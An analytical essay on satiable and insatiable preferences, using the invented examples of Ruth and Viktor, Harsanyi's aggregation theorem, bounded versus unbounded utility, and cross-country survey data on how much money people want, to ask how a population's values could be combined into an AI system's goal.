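# Satiable and insatiable human preferences, and why the difference matters when a population's values are combined

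## Preferences, utility functions and the problem of combining them

A preference is satiable if some finite amount of resources fully satisfies it, and insatiable if more resources are always better by its own standard. The difference matters most when someone has to combine many people's preferences into one choice, as a parliament does when it sets a budget, or as developers would have to do if they built an AI system to act for a whole population.

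Suppose an AI acts for two people, Ruth and Viktor, and must decide how to divide a million units of resources between them. Ruth wants a good life for her family: a house, medical care, schooling, and some security that it will last. A thousand units are enough for all of it. Viktor wants as many monuments as possible, and each unit builds one more. The arithmetic would be the same if he wanted to create happy beings instead.

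The answer depends on whether their wants run out. Ruth's run out at a thousand units, so the AI can give her everything she wants and still leave Viktor 99.9% of the monuments he could ever have had, which means they hardly conflict. If Ruth's wants had no end either, every unit given to one would be a loss to the other, and the AI would need some rate of exchange between a monument and a further improvement in the life of Ruth's family. Even though Ruth's wants are limited, the AI may not choose this division. If it aims at the largest total, it has to check whether each unit, including the first thousand, does more for Ruth or for Viktor, and that comparison has no meaning until someone puts their wants on a common scale.

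### Utility functions and their free scale

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes a person prefers get higher numbers, and the gambles she prefers get higher expected numbers (the average over a gamble's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). If the numbers only had to rank outcomes, any numbers in the right order would do. Her preferences between gambles also determine how large the gaps between the numbers are relative to one another.

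The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to explain the method. You like Amsterdam least, Cardiff most and Bangkok somewhere in between. To place Bangkok, you consider a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and find the chance of Cardiff at which you like the lottery exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, and Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok gets 3/4. If Amsterdam is instead assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4. Each new number is the old one times 4, plus 1, and both sets imply the same choices between gambles. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b.

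Preferences therefore fix a utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contrasts length, where only the unit is a convention, with temperature, where the zero is too. Utility is like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can say that the step in utility from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, because that ratio is the same whichever zero and unit are chosen, but it makes no sense to call Cardiff "five times as good" as Amsterdam, because that ratio depends on the choice of zero.

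Whether a person's utility stops rising at some amount of resources depends only on her preferences, because changing the zero and unit of a utility scale cannot make a flat line slope. Ruth is therefore satiable on every scale. But Ruth's and Viktor's preferences alone do not determine how high her plateau is relative to his rising line.

### Comparing two people

Suppose Ruth and Viktor both have exactly the holiday preferences above, and the AI has one ticket to Cardiff and one to Bangkok. With both of them on the scale 0, 3/4, 1, the total is 1.75 whoever gets Cardiff. Now put Viktor on the equally valid scale 1, 4, 5. The total is 5.75 if Viktor gets Cardiff and Ruth gets Bangkok, but only 5 if they swap, though nobody's preferences have changed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the shared ranking is consistent with one traveller loving Cardiff and the other finding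 it merely the least bad option.

Anyone who wants to add utilities must therefore assume something about how one person's unit compares with another's. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) distinguishes comparisons of differences (who gains more) from comparisons of levels (who is worse off). Adding utilities requires comparable differences, while a rule that gives priority to the worst-off person requires comparable levels.

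Harsanyi thought it was possible to compare the satisfaction of different people, and noted that everybody does it, for example when you have a ticket to a Mozart concert that you can't use and wonder which of your friends would enjoy it most. In his theory, people's tastes differ because of their genes, upbringing and experience, and a single set of psychological laws connects those causes to the satisfaction a person gets from given resources. We know these laws badly, so we make mistakes, but a judgment that can be mistaken is not meaningless. He conceded that if a group of people claimed great joy from a very esoteric kind of abstract art that he didn't enjoy, he might have no way to tell whether they felt it or were deceiving themselves.

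That concession matters here. Ruth's wants belong among the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life, where Harsanyi thought the sceptics had exaggerated the difficulty of comparison, but Viktor's desire for monuments seems much closer to the abstract art example. So the comparison is hardest in the sort of case where we need it to combine a mixed population's values.

One could avoid the psychology by stipulating a scale, for instance one that puts everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports a standard objection that this equates a modest person's contentment with cheap food and the contentment of someone whom only caviar will satisfy, which is not obviously fair. The objection applies especially to Viktor, whose taste takes an extreme amount of resources to satisfy.

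### Harsanyi's theorem

There is nevertheless a strong argument for adding, and it comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that every individual obeys expected utility theory, meaning that a utility function of the kind described above represents how they rank gambles. Suppose that the collective ranking obeys it too. Suppose finally that the collective respects unanimity: where everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does the collective, and where everyone is indifferent, so is the collective. Then collective utility has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities,

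U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

with weights that stay the same whatever the outcome. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) judged Harsanyi's initial proof faulty and supplied another, so the theorem itself stands.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example with fruit to show why individual utilities are combined by adding them. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a scale from 0 (coconut) to 1 (banana). The collective scale runs from 0, where both get coconuts, to 1, where both get bananas. An apple is worth *a* to Ann, and a strawberry is worth *s* to Bob. The problem is to find the collective value of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry.

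In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether Ann gets her apple and Bob his strawberry, or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets their fruit, and the other gets a coconut. Each has an even chance of getting their fruit in both gambles, so neither cares which one they face, and a collective ranking that respects their preferences must be indifferent too. The first gamble is worth half the value of both getting their fruit. The second is worth half the value of only Ann getting hers plus half the value of only Bob getting his. So the value of both getting their fruit equals the sum of the values of each getting it alone.

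Let w be the collective value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and v the collective value of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. The collective preferences must match Ann's preferences between gambles when Bob's fruit doesn't change, so her apple contributes a·w. Bob's strawberry contributes s·v for the same reason, and the total is a·w + s·v.

If both fruits are replaced with bananas, the total has to be 1, so w + v = 1. For two people, the theorem therefore determines everything except a single number between 0 and 1, which sets how much Ann counts relative to Bob. The premises hold equally well at w = 0.5 and w = 0.99.

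Harsanyi proposed giving everyone equal weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarises his reasoning that someone who might turn out to be any member of society, and who is neutral about risk, should give each an equal chance. But "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone has fixed the scales of the utility functions, since doubling all of Viktor's utility numbers and halving his weight changes nothing. Fixing the scales requires the comparison between people that preferences couldn't supply. Philosophers disagree about how the theorem relates to such comparisons. John Broome held that it presupposes them, and Richard Jeffrey that it yields them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with a more recent view that it does neither. Their derivation supports this view, because w and v enter it from outside, as collective judgments about Ann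 and Bob.

### A goal drawn from a whole population

An alignment target is whatever an AI system's makers intend it to pursue. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as candidates, and distinguishes the problem of choosing among them from the problem of finding out what people want. A population-level target is a goal derived from the preferences of everyone, or of a very large group.

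The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition, which *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed as the goal for a superintelligent machine. Roughly, the machine would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates the idea with a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade, and you bring that because you expect your friend would ask for it if they had seen inside. The proposal extends this inference to what people would want if they knew more facts, had considered more arguments, and knew themselves better, perhaps with more self-control. "Coherent" refers to the wants on which most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably agree. If nearly everyone would want not to be killed but people would still differ about pizza toppings,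 the machine should prevent killing and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

Some researchers doubt that enough agreement would emerge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that the proposal treats humanity's moral disagreements as if they all came from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. Leaving the disputed parts alone works reasonably well for pizza but poorly for Ruth and Viktor, because leaving a stock of resources alone still divides it, usually in favour of whoever already holds it.

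On Arbital's account, the proposal differs from a plain majority vote because a few people with a strong preference can outweigh many with a weak one. A minority who care about animals could therefore protect them against a largely indifferent majority. This is attractive, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and the scale of each person's utility function is arbitrary. A commenter on the page considers the possibility that superintelligence might make resources so plentiful that nobody needs to fight over them. The commenter accepts this insofar as people want happy, normal lives, but notes that many people also have preferences about the world at large. Those preferences almost necessarily compete, since fulfilling any of them takes resources.

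A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, uses the theorem to propose that people agree on a way to normalise everyone's utility function and then add the functions together. It argues that any other method risks a choice that is worse for everyone. The discussion under the post shows how much depends on the normalisation. Asked about a person who draws vastly more utility from resources than anybody else, one participant answers that you can multiply that person's function by a small coefficient. Somebody then has to choose the coefficient, because the theorem doesn't determine it.

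Another reply is to reject the theorem's premise that the collective obeys expected utility theory. One agent cares only whether 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, another cares only whether 90% becomes staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. Both prefer a coin toss between the two outcomes to a fight, because it gives each a 50% chance, whereas choosing either outcome for certain leaves one of them with nothing. But no weighted sum can rank the toss above both certain outcomes, because the toss's value is exactly the average of theirs. Anyone who thinks the toss is better than either has to give up the premise. That seems a real drawback of the theorem, and it arises when the agents want too much for both to be satisfied.

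The usual way to train today's systems is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and these systems pursue nothing like coherent extrapolated volition. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method assumes that a single true reward lies behind all the ratings, so when raters disagree, it combines their preferences implicitly, by a rule that nobody openly chose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this rule amounts to the Borda count, a voting method that scores options by their places in people's rankings. Some researchers do start from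 a stated target. For example, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify aiming at the average utility of all users.

Ratings also differ from preferences in what they measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rater usually judges whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which isn't the same as what she wants all things considered. When she compares two answers about tax law, she isn't choosing how much of the world's resources should go to monuments. Whether her wants run out doesn't affect her ratings, so the data would not reveal it.

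With a population-level target, somebody has to choose the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. That choice alone can decide the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three options, three respectable voting rules produce three different winners. Voting rules such as the Borda count use only rankings. Summing selects the option with the greatest total utility, and people who sum often normalise first, rescaling each utility function to a common standard so that nobody counts for more merely because of their units. Maximin selects the option that is best for whoever is worst off. The Nash bargaining solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution select a deal that every party could accept in place of the fallback outcome, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. These two need no common scale for Ruth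 and Viktor, but someone must specify what happens to the million units if the two can't agree.

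## What it means for a preference to be satiable

Ruth wants no more than a thousand units, while Viktor always wants more. Other people may lie anywhere between them, and the usual terms for these intermediate cases ("satiable", "bounded", "diminishing returns") mean different things. Someone who always wants more can still be nearly content with very little, and someone whose wants have a limit can still compete for every unit in practice. To distinguish these cases, let R be the resources devoted to what a person wants, and u(R) her utility.

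### Five notions and four formulas

Ruth has a satiation point, an amount s that fully satisfies her preference. The simplest formula for her utility from R units of resources is u(R) = min(R/s, 1), the smaller of R/s and 1. If s = 1,000, her utility rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as R goes from 0 to 1,000, then stays at 1. Viktor's utility is linear in resources, u(R) = R, so twice as many units are worth twice as much to him.

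A bounded utility function has a ceiling that no outcome exceeds, but it may not have a satiation point. For example, u(R) = R/(R + k) equals 50% at R = k, 90% at 9k and 99% at 99k, but never reaches 100%. A person with this function would always accept another unit of R, so strictly speaking her preference is insatiable, even though her utility has a ceiling.

Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit adds less utility than the one before. The standard example is u(R) = log R, where going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. As Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, diminishing returns don't guarantee a ceiling on total utility. The gains also have to shrink fast enough. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any given number, while gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and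 so on never add up to more than 2. The marginal utility of log R falls as 1/R, which is too slow for a ceiling. For R/(R + k), it falls roughly as 1/R² once R is large, which is fast enough.

Economists also use a condition called local non-satiation, which holds if, whatever bundle of goods a person has, she would prefer some other bundle that differs from it only slightly. They assume it because it implies that consumers spend their whole budget. The condition is very weak. The other bundle can be better by any amount, so log R, R/(R + k) and R all meet it. One endless want is also enough. If Ruth collected stamps and could never have too many, her preferences would be locally non-satiated even though a thousand units still covered her house, her medical care and the children's schooling. If we know only that a population meets the condition, we can therefore infer almost nothing about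 how much its members would compete.

The last notion compares a want with the stock available to meet it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call values "resource-satiable" if a minute fraction of total resources would be enough to realise them. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of it would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. World output would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, or double about six times, to reach that size. In 2017, giving everyone the same income would have taken more than twice the world's output. The same want is therefore resource-satiable only in the richer world. Likewise, Ruth needs 0.1% of a stock of a million units, but half of a stock of two thousand.

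The four formulas combine these properties in different ways:

| Utility function | Satiation point | Some nearby bundle is always better | Each unit adds less than the last | Ceiling | Resource-satiable, given 10²⁰ units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(R/s, 1), with s = 1,000 | 1,000 | Only below 1,000 | No: constant, then zero | Yes | Yes |
| R/(R + k), with k = 1,000 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
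| log R | None | Yes | Yes | No | Nearly: 1% gives 90% of the gain |
| R | None | Yes | No | No | No |

### Why "unbounded" doesn't mean "hard to satisfy"

Bostrom and his co-authors estimate that our descendants could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. Suppose the upper figure is right, and a person's utility is log R, where R is their resources measured in stars and the logarithm is to base 10. Their utility is then 0 with the resources of one star and 20 with the resources of all of them.

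She is halfway to the maximum achievable gain, at a utility of 10, when she has 10¹⁰ stars, which is one ten-billionth of the total. She has 90% of the gain at 10¹⁸ stars, which is 1% of the total, so the remaining 99% of the stars would add only the last tenth. These percentages don't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of her utility scale, because they are ratios of differences in utility. "Halfway" means that she is indifferent between 10¹⁰ stars for certain and a fair coin toss that gives her either all the stars or just one.

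The figures depend on how much she starts with. The share she needs for half the gain is the square root of the ratio of her starting amount to the total. If she starts with a millionth of a star, she gets half the gain at 10⁷ stars, and so looks even easier to satisfy. But her utility has no ceiling wherever she starts, so sorting people by whether their utility is bounded would put her with Viktor, even though she belongs much closer to Ruth when dividing up resources.

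It is also easy to make the opposite mistake, because a utility function with a ceiling can be almost linear over all the resources within reach. Suppose someone's utility is R/(R + k), where R is the number of stars she gets and k is 10³⁰. All 10²⁰ reachable stars would take her only one ten-billionth of the way to her ceiling, and half of them would give her 50.0000000025% of the utility that all of them would. If another person's utility rose linearly until she was satiated at 10³⁰ stars, it would be exactly linear over the reachable range. Anyone dividing the reachable stars could treat both people just as they treat Viktor.

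Preferences are easier to combine when a small share of the resources provides a large part of the achievable gain. A ceiling or satiation point only helps if it is low compared with the total resources available.

### The doubling gamble

A simple way to tell these people apart is to ask each of them whether they would stake the world on a 50% chance of doubling it. If they win, there is twice as much of everything they value, and if they lose, there is nothing.

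Viktor is indifferent between keeping R and taking a 50% chance of 2R with nothing otherwise, because half of 2R is R. If the chance rises to 51%, he accepts the bet every time it is offered. Ten rounds give him about a 1 in 840 chance of ending with 1,024 times what he started with, and otherwise he ends with nothing. By his own standard, the ten bets together are worth 22% more than keeping what he has.

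Once Ruth has her thousand units, she refuses the bet unless she is certain to win, because more units are worth nothing to her and she could lose the ones she has. But if she has 400 units, 800 would be worth twice as much to her, so she is as indifferent to the bet as Viktor is.

A person with resources R and utility R/(R + k) accepts a double-or-nothing bet on everything she has if her chance of winning exceeds (2R + k)/(2R + 2k). This threshold is 50.5% when she has a hundredth of k, 75% when she has k, and 95% when she has 9k. The less she has relative to k, the closer the threshold is to 50% and the more her betting resembles Viktor's.

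A person with log utility never accepts a bet that would either double her R stars or leave her with none, because log R goes to minus infinity as R goes to zero. If losing would leave her with one star instead, she accepts when her chance of winning exceeds log R/log(2R), which is 98.5% if she has 10²⁰ stars. Her utility is unbounded, yet she refuses far better odds than the person with a ceiling at k = 10³⁰, who would accept a 51% chance.

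The test therefore detects how sharply utility bends near the present amount, not whether there is a ceiling further up. People can also refuse for other reasons. Most think it wrong to gamble with everyone's lives, whatever they think about a second Earth. Some theories of rational choice also separate caution about risk from the value of the prize. Beckstead and Thomas describe Lara Buchak's theory, which transforms the probabilities instead of bending the utilities. For example, someone whose utility is linear but who treats a chance p as if it were p² would demand a 71% chance of doubling before accepting the gamble.

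One could tell her apart from someone whose utility has a ceiling by repeating the question at different levels of wealth. She demands a 71% chance whether she has one star or a billion, whereas a person with utility R/(R + k) demands better odds the richer they are.

### Does coherence require a ceiling?

There is a well-known argument that nobody can coherently be like Viktor, and it would simplify matters if that were true. The argument starts with the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected prize, since (1/2)·2 = (1/4)·4 = (1/8)·8 = 1, so the total is infinite. A person who values money linearly should pay any price to play, although she will most likely win only a few dollars.

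Daniel Bernoulli's remedy was diminishing marginal utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the game is worth only about $4 to someone whose utility is the logarithm of the amount. But raising the prizes restores the problem. If they are $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, their logarithms to base 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. The same problem arises for any utility function without a ceiling, because one can always find outcomes with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on.

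Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that the trouble isn't infinite value as such. Lin, in their example, values money linearly and owns a ticket for the game. A version of the game that stops after n tosses is worth exactly n dollars to her, and the full game is better than every such version, so her ticket is worth more to her than any sum of money. Yet the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum, and whatever it pays, she would rather have kept the ticket.

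Now a stranger offers to swap Lin's ticket for one just like it, based on a different coin, and to add $100. The ride to the stranger's house costs her $50, but the deal looks good, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's coin has already come up heads on the fourth toss, which makes that ticket worth $16. She now prefers her own unresolved ticket to the $116 she would get from the swap, so she refuses and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's coin had shown, so she could have foreseen that staying at home was certain to be better.

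Lin has broken what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose you list the ways things might turn out. If you would prefer B to A whichever one proved true, you should prefer B to A now. Leonard Savage built his theory of rational choice on the version for finite lists. Russell and Isaacs extend it to infinite lists and argue that the reasons for the finite version carry over, since people who break either version sometimes pay to avoid information, or choose a plan when a better one was plainly available. The extended principle rules out utility functions that assign ordinary numbers to outcomes and have no upper limit. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane note that Savage's theory already requires bounded utility.

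A forum post, *Utility need not be bounded*, disputes this by replacing Savage's axioms with others that permit unbounded utility. These axioms give the St Petersburg game a kind of second-class status and exclude from the start games whose prizes alternate between gains and losses. The conclusion therefore depends on which infinite gambles one insists on ranking. Russell and Isaacs also weaken it themselves, noting that a ceiling on utility is sufficient but not strictly necessary for meeting their principle. Their character Maggie thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, so any chance of the aquarium, however small, outweighs the park. No numerical utility function can represent her preferences, with or without a ceiling, but she still satisfies the principle because there is no endless sequence of outcomes each at least twice as good as the last.

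Even if the argument succeeds, it has little effect on how resources are divided between Ruth and Viktor, because it requires utility to have an upper limit but doesn't determine how high that limit is. Viktor can satisfy the Countable Sure Thing Principle with the utility function R/(R + k), where k is 10³⁰ monuments, and he will still compete for every reachable star.

### What a ceiling costs

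A ceiling also has drawbacks, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a story. You are on your deathbed, with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then a hundred years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on, multiplying the years by ten each time. Every trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

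Suppose someone who is certain of one year of life is offered a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by a tenth of a percent. Someone whose utility is linear in years of life accepts every trade. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. Someone whose utility from R years is R/(R + 100) accepts five trades, which give her a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, and refuses the sixth, which would give her a slightly lower chance of a million. Beckstead and Thomas call this timid, though stopping there seems sensible. They show that any theory of the value of gambles must be reckless or timid, or else allow that A is better than B and B is better than C without A being better than C. Under expected utility theory, a preference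 is timid exactly when its utility has a ceiling.

With log utility (strictly log(1 + R), so that immediate death counts as zero), she stops after about a thousand trades, when her chance of avoiding immediate death is down to 37%. But the devil can persuade her to resume trading by making the number of years grow faster, because her utility has no upper limit and some offer is always big enough.

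The more serious problem is that if the value of good lives has a ceiling, how much it matters to create or improve lives here depends on how many good lives there already are elsewhere, beyond our influence. Beckstead and Thomas think it absurd that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might have only trivial value because things went well in distant galaxies long ago.

This objection doesn't apply to Ruth. She wants a house for her own family, and a house in another galaxy brings her no closer to that. A ceiling is easy to defend for wants about one's own life but hard to defend for wants about how much good there is in the world. So the arguments against ceilings give no reason to think that everybody is secretly like Viktor, but they are a problem for people who care impartially about the whole universe and want to be easily satisfied.

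### Ceilings on the universe and ceilings on our share

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) examine that kind of impartial view in *No Easy Eutopia*. They ask how hard it would be to reach a "mostly-great" future, one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. They measure value by gambles much like the doubling gamble. One future is more than twice as good as a second if a coin toss between the first and extinction is better than the second for certain. They call a view easygoing if many likely futures are mostly great by its standard, and fussy if few are.

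Views can be sorted by how the greatest attainable value grows with resources. On a linear view, it grows in proportion to them. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. How resources are used probably matters greatly on linear views too, because some ways of using a given amount of matter and energy are likely to be far better than the rest, and once all the resources are taken, greater scale can't make up for mediocre use. Two people with different linear views may therefore disagree about how to use every galaxy.

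Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views that are sublinear (growing more slowly than in proportion) but unbounded, because they consider them less plausible and fussier than sublinear views with a ceiling. This seems too quick, because an unbounded view need not be fussy about quantity. Log utility is unbounded, and by the calculation above, it reaches half the achievable gain with one ten-billionth of the reachable stars, while a bounded view with a remote ceiling needs half the stars.

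Their main point about ceilings is that it matters what the ceiling applies to. Suppose someone thinks the value of the universe as a whole is bounded. The universe is probably vast compared with the part we can reach, and may contain many other civilisations. Let B be the good that exists elsewhere, r the good we add, and u the function that gives the universe's value from the total good in it. Our contribution is then u(B + r) − u(B). If r is tiny compared with B, any smooth u is nearly straight between B and B + r, so our contribution is roughly proportional to r.

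With B = 10³⁰ and r at most 10²⁰, the slope of R/(R + k) changes by no more than about two parts in ten billion, whatever k is, so half the reachable resources are worth almost exactly half as much as all of them. The same holds for log R, so even the easily satisfied person with log utility has preferences like Viktor's if the R in her formula counts good things everywhere. The one exception is someone with a true satiation point, to whom nothing we do matters if B already exceeds that point.

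To be easygoing, then, someone has to put the ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes, not on the value of the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill object, among other things, that such a person can prefer an option with worse odds of reaching every level of overall goodness. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the rest of the universe contains 10 units of good or none. Option X adds 4 units either way, so the total is 14 or 4. Option Y subtracts 5 in the first case and adds 15 in the second, so the total is 5 or 15. Y is the better gamble over totals, because its higher total beats X's (15 against 14) and so does its lower one (5 against 4), with all four equally likely. But someone who applies the curve R/(R + 1) to the difference made, and its mirror image to losses, gives X an expected score of 0.8 and Y about 0.05.

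A second difficulty is how to combine good and bad. Suppose humanity can produce either 10 units of good with 1 of bad, or 5 units of good with none. One method subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the curve R/(R + 1) to the result, which gives 0.90 for the mixed outcome and 0.83 for the pure one. The other applies the curve to good and bad separately and then subtracts, which gives 0.41 for the mixed outcome and still 0.83 for the pure one.

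Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate method more natural, but it makes the view fussy in a new way. If one solar system's worth of flourishing would be enough to get halfway to the ceiling, then one solar system's worth of misery would cancel at least half of the achievable value, even in a civilisation spread across all the reachable stars. Subtracting the bad from the good first avoids this but has another strange result. If a million galaxies of good things exactly offset a million galaxies of bad things, adding one happy society around one star would take the future from being as good as extinction to being mostly great.

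Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing moral views are a narrow and not very plausible group. This is a strong criticism of moral theories but a weaker prediction about people, who may well hold views that violate a dominance principle they have never heard of. An AI whose goal came from people's present preferences would have to work with those views as they are. The objections to easygoing views would matter more if the AI's goal came from what people would want after long reflection, and Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect reflection to make people more easygoing.

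### Wants that replace one another, and faint linear tails

Some preferences are hard to classify with any of these definitions. Suppose each of Ruth's wants is satiable, but as soon as she satisfies one, she develops another. First she wants a house, then a garden, then a boat. Whether her preferences are satiable overall depends on how much the new wants cost and how much they matter to her.

If every want takes s units to satisfy and matters equally, her total is R/s, so her utility is linear, like Viktor's, even though each want is satiable. If the wants matter equally but each takes twice as many units as the last, R units satisfy about log₂(R/s + 1) of them, and her utility is logarithmic. If each want takes s units but matters half as much as the one before, her total has a ceiling of twice the value of the first want. So people could always find something new to want under every formula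 except one with a strict satiation point.

A want may stop counting once it is satisfied, because a more demanding one can replace it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare our ideas about utopia to the hedonic treadmill, on which we think some particular thing would make our lives nearly perfect, then raise our standards once we have it. Someone whose standards rise this way has a preference today that can be fully satisfied, but next year the same things will leave her dissatisfied. Satiability is defined by a preference's own standard, so the definition classifies each year's preference correctly but doesn't determine which year's preference to count. Whoever combines people's preferences has to decide that, and the decision determines whether she is treated as needing a fixed amount or an open-ended supply.

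The other hard case is a steep satiable part followed by a faint linear tail. Suppose Ruth wants a thousand units for her family and also has a very slight preference for more monuments. Her utility from R units might be min(R/1,000, 1) + R/10¹². With the million units of the original example, the tail contributes one millionth as much as the satiable part. She would need a 99.9999% chance of winning to stake all her units on doubling them, so her choices would be practically indistinguishable from those of the original Ruth. With 10¹² units, the two parts are equal, and she would accept the bet at a two-in-three chance of winning. With 10²⁰ units, the tail is worth a hundred million times as much as the satiable part, and she would accept at barely over 50%.

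Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses a general form of this, called quasilinear utility, U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on oneself, y is spending on moral goods, f has diminishing returns, and g is roughly linear. A person with such preferences spends on herself until another unit would add more utility if spent on moral goods, then spends the rest on those. If f is log x (the natural logarithm) and g is y/10¹², she stops spending on herself at 10¹² units, which is one hundred-millionth of her resources if she has 10²⁰ units.

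Forethought adds that the linear part may not be a preference for what is actually good. It could equally be a wish for endless temples to a favourite god. A linear part this weak would be very hard to detect in how people behave now, because nobody has anything like 10¹² units to spend. Someone could therefore pass every practical test for being satiable today and still want nearly all of a much larger stock. In a sum of utilities or a bargain over such a stock, the linear part could account for most of what that person stands to gain, even though it makes no difference to their present choices.

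## Evidence on how much people want for themselves

Ruth and Viktor are invented, so we need evidence to tell how many real people resemble either of them. Researchers have asked people how much money they want, recorded how they feel at different incomes, and looked at how much they will pay for a gamble. These methods measure preferences only indirectly, and the people studied all had far less than one star's worth of resources.

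### Picking a prize for an ideal life

The simplest way to find out how much people want is to ask them. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, surveyed 7,860 people in 42 samples from 33 countries. They asked each person to imagine an "absolutely ideal life", without worrying about whether it was realistic, and to consider how much money they wanted in it.

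People answered by choosing one of eight hypothetical lotteries. The prizes started at $10,000 and increased tenfold each time, up to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. The odds were the same in every lottery, so nobody had a reason to pick a smaller prize for better odds. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that he and Bongiorno used lotteries because people who imagine earning a fortune may also imagine the long hours, risky investments or crimes it would take.

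Anyone who always wants more money should choose the $100 billion, but fewer than a quarter of the participants did, according to Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, which puts the share at 8% to 39% across countries. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth*, gives 8% for China, 32% for the United States and 39% for Indonesia. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reports in *So you want to be very rich?* that about half the people in Argentina, India and Russia wanted roughly $1 million or less, while most Americans wanted at least about $100 million. These sums have to last a lifetime, and Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life?* points out that $1 million gives a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78 only $25,000 a year.

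Younger people and city-dwellers chose the top prize more often, though age mattered less in poorer countries. Gender, education, social class and a country's level of economic development made no meaningful difference. The top prize was more popular in countries where people accept inequality and put the group before the individual, but Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) notes that very few people chose it in China, which fits that description.

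The shape of the distribution may be the most useful result for dividing resources. According to Reynolds, choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, declined until very few people wanted $1 billion, then rose again at $100 billion, the largest prize. It looks as if most people had a definite sum in mind and a substantial minority wanted as much as they could get. If satiation points were simply spread out, with fewer people at each higher amount, the largest prize should have been the least popular of the big ones.

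The people in that minority aren't necessarily like Viktor. Someone with log utility would also take the $100 billion, because more is always better for her. So would someone with utility R/(R + k), who might be 99.9% content with 0.1% of the prize. The lottery can show that a person has a satiation point, but it groups together everyone without one, however easy they are to satisfy. That group also includes anyone who would be fully satisfied with $50 billion, because no larger prize was available.

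The choice of small prizes is puzzling for a different reason. Someone fully satisfied by $10 million should be indifferent between that and $100 billion, because they could give the extra money away. People who chose $10 million may have thought that great wealth would make their lives worse. Or they may have answered a slightly different question, about how much they would need. In that case, many of them would still take the larger prize if offered a choice between the two. We would then have learned what they regard as enough, but not where their utility stops rising.

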